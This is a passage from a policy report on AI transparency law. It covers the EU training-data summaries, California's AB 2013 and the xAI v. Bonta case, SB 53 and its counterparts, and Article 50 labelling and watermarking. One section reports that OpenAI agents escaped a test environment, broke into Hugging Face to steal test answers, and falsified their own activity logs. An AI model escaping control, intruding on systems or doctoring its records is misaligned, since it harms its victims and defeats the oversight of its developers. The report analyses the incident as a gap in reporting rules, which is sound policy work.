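The template does not require a list of works either, because the Commission thinks this would go beyond a summary. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list of domains. The AI Office will check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used a particular work.

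### Grading the summaries

Providers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce this duty for the first year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed a way to grade the summaries (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By January 2026 their search had found five, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

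Their method breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its contact details. An evaluator answers each with 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and a second person checks the answers. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, gives the questions weights from 1 to 25 in its *Methodology* (2026). The answers produce a transparency score, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which measures whether people can easily find and understand it.

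| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, an open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The first four show that a small organisation can fill in the template properly. Microsoft's low scores may be slightly unfair, because its document resembled the template but Microsoft did not call it a public summary. Still, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it follows privacy laws.

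A high score doesn't guarantee that a summary is true, because the evaluators could not inspect the training data and assumed that a provider's statements were correct unless the summary contained discrepancies. A high usefulness score also doesn't mean that a rights holder would find the summary useful. Bria AI's summary scored 94.7% for usefulness, but the company says that it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The template would not have required the summary to identify the photographers whose pictures the company had licensed. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their method with rights holders or other users of the summaries.

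On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. The lab thought another 20 models lacked a summary they needed. Its later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), has 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one. The numbers of missing summaries are preliminary, partly because one summary can cover several models. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second one if it built Sol from Luna.

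Most large developers now publish a summary, but their grades are mediocre. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness (a score between 40% and 50%). By contrast, two small models from the French company Pleias got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness.

In August the lab described these main defects:

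- **Summaries were hard to find.** OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation.
- **Their scope was unclear.** Google published one document for a whole family of models, despite significant differences in how it had trained them.
- **Sources were missing.** No provider listed the domains it had crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the version, and some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers.
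- **The wording was vague.** Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

The missing versions matter because Common Crawl regularly releases new collections of web pages, and anyone can look up what a particular collection contains. A newspaper that knew which version was used could check whether its articles were in it. Website owners also cannot block a particular crawler without knowing its name.

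The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for complaints. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says that the Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty. The Office can demand corrections, and the Commission can impose fines and restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The domain lists would be an easy place to start, because the Office can see that a list is missing without inspecting anyone's data.

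### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the training datasets. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must address. Most have some counterpart in the EU template.

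| Topic in AB 2013 | Nearest field in the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets and top domains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if need be | Size bands |
| 4. Types of data points | Types of content |
| 5. Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | No separate field, though descriptions of unnamed datasets can mention copyright |
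| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Licensed data |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | User data, and descriptions of unnamed datasets |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | Only opt-outs and illegal content |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Dates |
| 11. When it first used the data | None |
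| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Synthetic data, with the names of the models |

AB 2013 covers more subjects than the EU template but has no detailed form, so a developer can answer in very general terms. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure, which sorts the data for all the company's systems into a few broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The disclosure gives around 2018 as the start of collection. A novelist would learn very little from this, since "public material" could include almost anything on the internet. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a group that supports the law, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as companies working to comply.

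The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI, a state legislative committee expected it to be enforced through California's general unfair competition law.

### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

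On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. California had argued that xAI could not sue at all, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI won this point, because it clearly did not want to disclose any more and the state would not rule out taking action against it. The judge then considered three constitutional claims.

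**Takings.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and xAI argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would be such a taking. In its complaint in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI wrote that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Simpson, 2026). The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not identified one. xAI conceded in the complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not claim that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts can usually receive such details under seal, so xAI might still be able to prove this claim without making its secrets public.

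**Speech.** xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the judge should apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law was closely tailored to a compelling interest. The judge found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information that helps them choose between AI products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts apply an even milder test to some factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but the judge noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertisements.

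The judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he said the litigation might show that high-level summaries have limited value, or that California demands more disclosure than it needs. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

xAI argued that the law is too vague for developers to know when they have disclosed enough, because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is not exhaustive. The judge replied that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that a list can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He did not decide whether "training" data and "development" data mean different things in the law.

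xAI appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. In its brief, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that the judge had recognised that "consumer curiosity" was not a sufficient interest and then speculated that California might later prove a better one. California answered that transparency to the public is "an important governmental interest", as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, took California's side. Its page on the case, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

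The level of detail creates a problem for both sides. California has to argue that the summaries are detailed enough to help consumers but too general to reveal secrets. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, but doubts that the same information is useful to consumers. Both positions are possible, because a rival's engineers can learn more from a list of sources than an ordinary user can. But the less detail California accepts, the harder it will be to show that the summaries serve a substantial interest. OpenAI's short list of broad groups would not help the state much.

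The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, and AB 2013 remains in force. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify transparency laws that have nothing to do with training data.

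### Can a rights holder find out whether a developer used their work?

The answer depends on how the work reached the model. The table assumes that the provider has filled in the EU template completely.

| Route to the model | What the summary would show | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A novel in a large public dataset | The dataset's name, usually with a link | Whether the provider removed the novel before training |
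| A novel in a smaller public dataset | A general description | The dataset's name |
| Articles scraped from a newspaper's website | The newspaper's domain, if it is in the top 10% | Which articles the provider used |
| Drawings scraped from an illustrator's small website | The kinds of website scraped | The illustrator's domain |
| A book licensed through a publisher | That the provider has licences for text | The publisher and the book |

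A novelist whose book is in a large public dataset could download the dataset and search it. A match would be strong evidence but not proof, because developers often filter datasets before training. A newspaper with a big website would have a good chance of finding its domain on the list, but none of the summaries the AI Accountability Lab had examined by August contained such a list. The illustrator would probably learn nothing. In all three cases, a work's absence from the summary would not show that the developer hadn't used it.

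AB 2013 would help even less. It requires the developer to state whether its datasets include any copyrighted material, and for a large language model the answer is almost certainly yes.

A summary is therefore mainly a source of leads. The Commission suggests that rights holders in a dispute with a provider try mediation or use EU rules that let a court order disclosure in an infringement case. A court is more likely to order disclosure if the claimant can point to a named dataset that contains their book.

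A lookup service would probably help rights holders more than a longer summary would. The provider would keep its list of sources private but tell verified owners whether their domain or title was on it. Without this verification, rivals could reconstruct the list by submitting thousands of names. The Commission's voluntary recommendation already describes something like this service for domains. The service would still miss copies that the provider's records do not identify, such as a chapter a fan pasted into a forum.

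## Governance transparency: disclosing how an organisation manages risk

Governance transparency covers how an organisation manages risk: which risks it assessed, what test result would stop a release, who makes that decision, who outside the organisation tested the system, and what has gone wrong so far. A company can disclose all of this even if nobody can explain how its model works. Similarly, paracetamol manufacturers can report their trials and the drug's side effects, although pharmacologists still argue about how it relieves pain.

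### Three sets of rules for the largest developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The state's law on training data, AB 2013, is separate. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that a legislature may prescribe the wrong precautions if it acts early and leave people unprotected if it waits. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it.

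According to the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The main duties are:

- **Framework.** A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it. The framework covers matters such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the security of the model's parameters. If the developer changes it materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
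- **Report at release.** With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card can contain all this.
- **Internal use.** A large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models that it uses internally. The default is every three months.
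- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- **Whistleblowers.** Frontier developers may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large ones must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

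A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control. A lender's scoring model that wrongly refused loans to a million people would not count.

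New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to California's law, with a few important differences. These include the deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul announced as 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay for the office, which may consider requiring further reports without the need for another law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*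 (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

The EU's counterpart is the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). It is for providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

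| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying duties from August 2026 |
| Risk framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | To the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public, at release at the latest | Similar to California | To the AI Office, before release |
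| Incident reports | To the state, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | To the state, within 72 hours | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | No special rules | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

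The public in the EU gets at most summaries of the framework and the model report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office receives much more than a Californian can read on a company's website. This detail suits the Office because it can test what it reads, but if it overlooks a weak assessment, few other people could notice.

According to the law firm BCLP, the EU deadlines include two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes in *EU AI Act* that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so companies have some room to decide that an incident doesn't qualify.

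### Federal attempts to override state law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

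Congress had already rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* reports that the state's attorney general objects to the federal communications regulator's inquiry into overriding state AI laws. It also mentions an earlier letter in which 36 attorneys general opposed another proposed ban, in a defence bill. SB 53 remains in force, although federal law could override it.

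### What the lender would have to record

The rules for frontier developers would cover the company that makes the language model behind the lender's chatbot, if that company is big enough, but not the lender. The lender's own duty comes from Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary employer using a hiring tool doesn't have to make this assessment.

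| What Article 27 asks for | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The score decides consumer-loan applications, with a pass mark of 560 |
| How long and how often | Every application, for the three years of the contract |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, including the self-employed and recent immigrants |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The model is wrong about a quarter of self-employed borrowers |
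| Human oversight | A loan officer reads a freelancer's bank statements before any refusal |
| What happens if the harm occurs | Who handles complaints, and who can switch the model off |

The fourth row depends on information from the seller, because a lender can't assess that risk without error rates for the self-employed. The lender may also reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one made by the seller. That saves work, but the seller does not know this lender's pass mark or how often its staff overrule the score.

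The lender must send its results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form and update the assessment when something in it changes. It doesn't have to publish anything. Article 27 also doesn't set a level of risk at which the lender must not use the system, so a lender could record a serious risk with a weak remedy and still have completed the assessment. The duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules and has the same exception for older systems.

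### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part and that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

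At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
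4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, so the third kind did not apply. The fourth kind came closer to applying, because a later investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Someone would still have to show that the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

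The first three kinds all require that harm has already happened. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these show what could cause the next crash, and an AI escape in which nobody got hurt is comparable to a near miss. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Does publishing a policy discipline a company?

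SB 53 leaves the content of a framework to the company, so much of its effect depends on an argument that publication will keep companies in line:

1. A company publishes a policy that commits it to certain conduct.
2. Outsiders can compare its conduct with the policy.
3. Departing from the policy costs the company more than following it.
4. So the company will follow its policy.

This approach is attractive because legislators don't need to know what a good policy looks like. But even if all the premises are true, it follows only that companies will do what they promised, and they may have promised very little.

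**Commitments can be vague.** An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that SB 53 sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose one developer promises outside testing of every model and skips it once, while another promises outside testing "where appropriate" and never does any. Only the first has clearly broken the law, even though it tests far more. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague.

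A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, concerned wording of this kind. OpenAI released the model in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and rated it a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI disputed this, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and reading it to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes the reply of Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group, that OpenAI was blaming unclear criteria "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan".

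OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it also wrote the framework, and a company shouldn't gain from its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write clearly. Publication still helped, since the watchdog needed both the published framework and the model's published safety report to make its accusation.

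Companies can also change their commitments. The Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier developers are quietly backing away from theirs, according to the broadcaster KQED. SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to do this quietly, because they must publish material changes with a justification, although the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

**Outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its published framework.** The evidence is usually in internal emails, test logs and minutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the public will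 get a yearly summary of incidents without company names. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the responsible Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

Outside investigators can examine only what the company lets them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to an 18-day period from 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. Their report is informative about what the agents did, but much less so about the company, which is the subject of governance transparency. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act.

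Employees can see more than investigators. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its protections to staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects engineers on other teams who report a breach of SB 53, but they have less protection when they report a danger that breaks no law, such as an escape below the reporting threshold.

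**Penalties can be small relative to revenue.** SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum for the larger company would be 3%, or $600 million. If a safeguard delayed a major release by a month, a large American developer could easily find it cheaper to risk the Californian fine than to accept the delay.

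Other laws can add to a company's liability. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. After the attack, OpenAI said it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during evaluations and its monitoring of internal tests, according to KQED.

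The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under these older, broader laws, plaintiffs can use a company's public assurances as evidence against it. OpenAI would be easier to defend if it had promised less, which supports the third premise and gives companies another reason to limit their promises.

The case supports the second premise less strongly. Hugging Face discovered the attack because it was the victim, and nobody could have found it by reading OpenAI's framework. A published policy seems to be most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators need a standard to judge the company by. To prevent the failure, someone would have to check regularly whether the company is following its policy. A law could require these checks and specify what the policy must include at a minimum, such as the test result at which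 the company will delay a release.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The best-known comparison of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have published since 2023. It covers much more than governance, including training data, computing power and economic impact. The researchers score each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, worth one point each. For the latest edition, in December 2025, seven companies submitted reports about themselves and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

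In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, at around 75, 35 and 15 points. The index also reports that the average score fell to 40 in 2025, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The indicators and the list of companies changed that year, but Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI concludes that individual companies really had become less open.

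In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the other nine. They averaged about five times as many points for disclosing what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Business customers can refuse to buy until they get answers, which may explain the gap better than how principled the companies are.

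The index scores disclosure, not safety. A company that admits it has no outside testers could earn the same point as one that describes a thorough outside test. Because the indicators carry equal points, a trivial disclosure counts as much as an important one, and companies that know the indicators can write documents to match. IBM's 95 points mean that it answered nearly all the questions. To find out whether a company kept to its own release threshold, the researchers would need its internal test results and the record of who approved the release. SB 53 does not require companies to publish either.

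## Communication transparency: telling people that AI is involved

Almost everyone who uses the internet now talks to AI systems or sees what they produce, while few people will ever read a developer's risk framework. Communication transparency means telling people that AI is involved. It is the shortest of the five disclosures, often only a sentence or a small icon. In the EU, most of the rules for it are in Article 50 of the AI Act.

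### Four duties and who bears them

| Duty | Who bears it | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive systems, Article 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious |
| Synthetic content, Article 50(2) | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark on generated or altered audio, images, video and text, and give people a way to detect it | Standard editing, such as correcting spelling |
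| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating | Lawful use against crime |
| Deepfakes and text on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Label the content as artificially generated or manipulated | For text, human review plus editorial responsibility |

The exception for fighting crime applies, in slightly different forms, to all four duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each one. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November it had published translations on its *Guidelines on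 transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, which describes the guidelines as adopted. The exact date of adoption matters little, because the guidelines are not binding and Article 50 itself has applied since August.

One product can trigger several duties. If a chatbot also generates images, its provider must tell users that the chatbot is an AI system and mark the images as AI-generated. A company that uses the chatbot to make a deepfake for an advertisement must label the deepfake.

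Emotion recognition means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. If the lender's phone system judged callers' moods from their voices, the lender would have to tell them, even if it had bought the software. Article 50 would not require it to say why it was doing this, although data protection law would. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups using the same kind of data. The Commission's example is an exhibition that photographs visitors to estimate their ages and puts a notice at each entrance. A notice does not make a system lawful, and the Act generally bans emotion recognition at work and in education.

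Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Its maker does not have to intend to deceive anyone. The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can count, but a video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. This reading fits the rule's purpose, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a court might not accept it. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still be disclosed, but the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

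The labelling duty does not cover people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, and the European Commission confirms that this includes deepfakes posted on social media. A platform that only distributes the deepfake is not a deployer either, so nobody has a duty under the AI Act to label it visibly, although the provider of the AI tool must still mark the file. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce the risks from deepfakes.

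### Four hard cases

Suppose the lender's chatbot opens with "Hi, I'm Sam, your assistant." This doesn't meet the lender's duty to tell customers they are dealing with AI, because Sam could be a person. Paragraph 38 of the guidelines also rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, general statements that a website uses AI, and technical descriptions such as "this system uses LLMs". Saying "You are chatting with an AI system" in the first message would be enough to start with. The Commission also expects periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, and a truthful answer whenever a customer asks what the bot is.

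If an employee properly reviews a drafted reply and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, and the lender doesn't have to give notice. The lender can't avoid giving notice just by having an employee who could step in.

When an AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table, Article 50(1) protects the person who answers, who never chose to use AI, as much as the customer who sent the agent. The agent's provider must design it to say that it is an AI at the start of the call, in words such as "This is an AI system calling for Ms Jansen." A distinctive tone can help but is not enough by itself.

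Paragraph 31 also requires the agent to disclose whom it is acting for. Article 50(1) mentions only that AI is involved, so a provider could dispute this addition, though most restaurants would require a name for a booking anyway. The Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. If another AI system answers the phone, there is nobody to inform, but the agent usually can't predict this.

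**A coding tool for professionals.** A code assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice, because its users know what it is. Source code needs no machine-readable mark either, even if it contains comments in ordinary language. This changes if the company opens the tool to the general public, since the Commission does not accept the "obvious" exception where children or people with little knowledge of AI may be among the users. It also changes if the tool works as an agent and writes to a stranger about a fault in their software. The stranger is not a user and has to be told. (The developers' own familiarity with the tool is no help to them.)

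Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI-written summary of its article about a town council's decision, and a journalist has lightly edited the summary. This is text on a matter of public interest, so the newspaper must label it unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Under paragraphs 134 and 135, a review must examine the substance and at least check the facts, and correcting the grammar is not enough.

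The amount of editing is therefore a poor guide to whether a journalist has reviewed the summary. Checking every claim counts as review even if the journalist changes nothing, but rewriting half the summary for style without checking anything does not. If the newspaper later has an AI system reformulate the approved text, it loses the exception. A summary that needs a label can carry the letters "AI" near the headline. The provider of the summarising tool must mark the output in all these cases, because a summary goes beyond standard editing.

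Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled summary was checked or should have been labelled. A careful newspaper would record who checked what, so that it could answer an inspector.

### How marking works

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a provider can meet the Act's marking duty. Signing is voluntary, as with the code for general-purpose models. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney, which both make image generators, had not signed.

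For most images, audio and video, the code requires two kinds of mark, because no single technique is good enough yet. One is signed metadata, which is information attached to a file:

1. The AI system writes into the file that the content is AI-generated.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the content.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key.
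4. Anyone's software can check the signature with a matching public key, and compute the hash again to see whether the content has changed.

IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. A forger can't alter the metadata without breaking the signature, but anyone can delete it, and a screenshot of the picture doesn't contain it.

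The other mark is a watermark, a pattern in the content itself that people can't perceive. In an image, it may consist of tiny changes to the pixels. In text, it has to be in the choice of words. A well-known method comes from John Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each token, a secret rule based on the previous token divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software nudges the model towards green ones. Someone who knows the rule can count them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a text with T tokens, of which G are green, gets the score

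z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text should have about as many green tokens as red ones and score near zero. The counts below are invented.

| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text would have as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, 200 tokens | 140 | 5.7 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| The same text after heavy rewording | 120 | 2.8 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| Marked, 20 tokens | 14 | 1.8 | About 6 in 100 |

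A detector that treated a score of 2.8 as proof of AI use would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every million human-written texts. This is why the code exempts very short text. Plain text can't carry metadata, and the code requires a watermark on it when it is longer than 200 tokens. However, the code lets providers restrict access to the detector for such text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers.

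A mark is useful only if somebody can read it. Signatories must offer a free detection tool, although smaller signatories may charge very heavy users. Fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each provider's tool, according to an IPTC analysis reposted in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Signatories could do this with a shared detector or with a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

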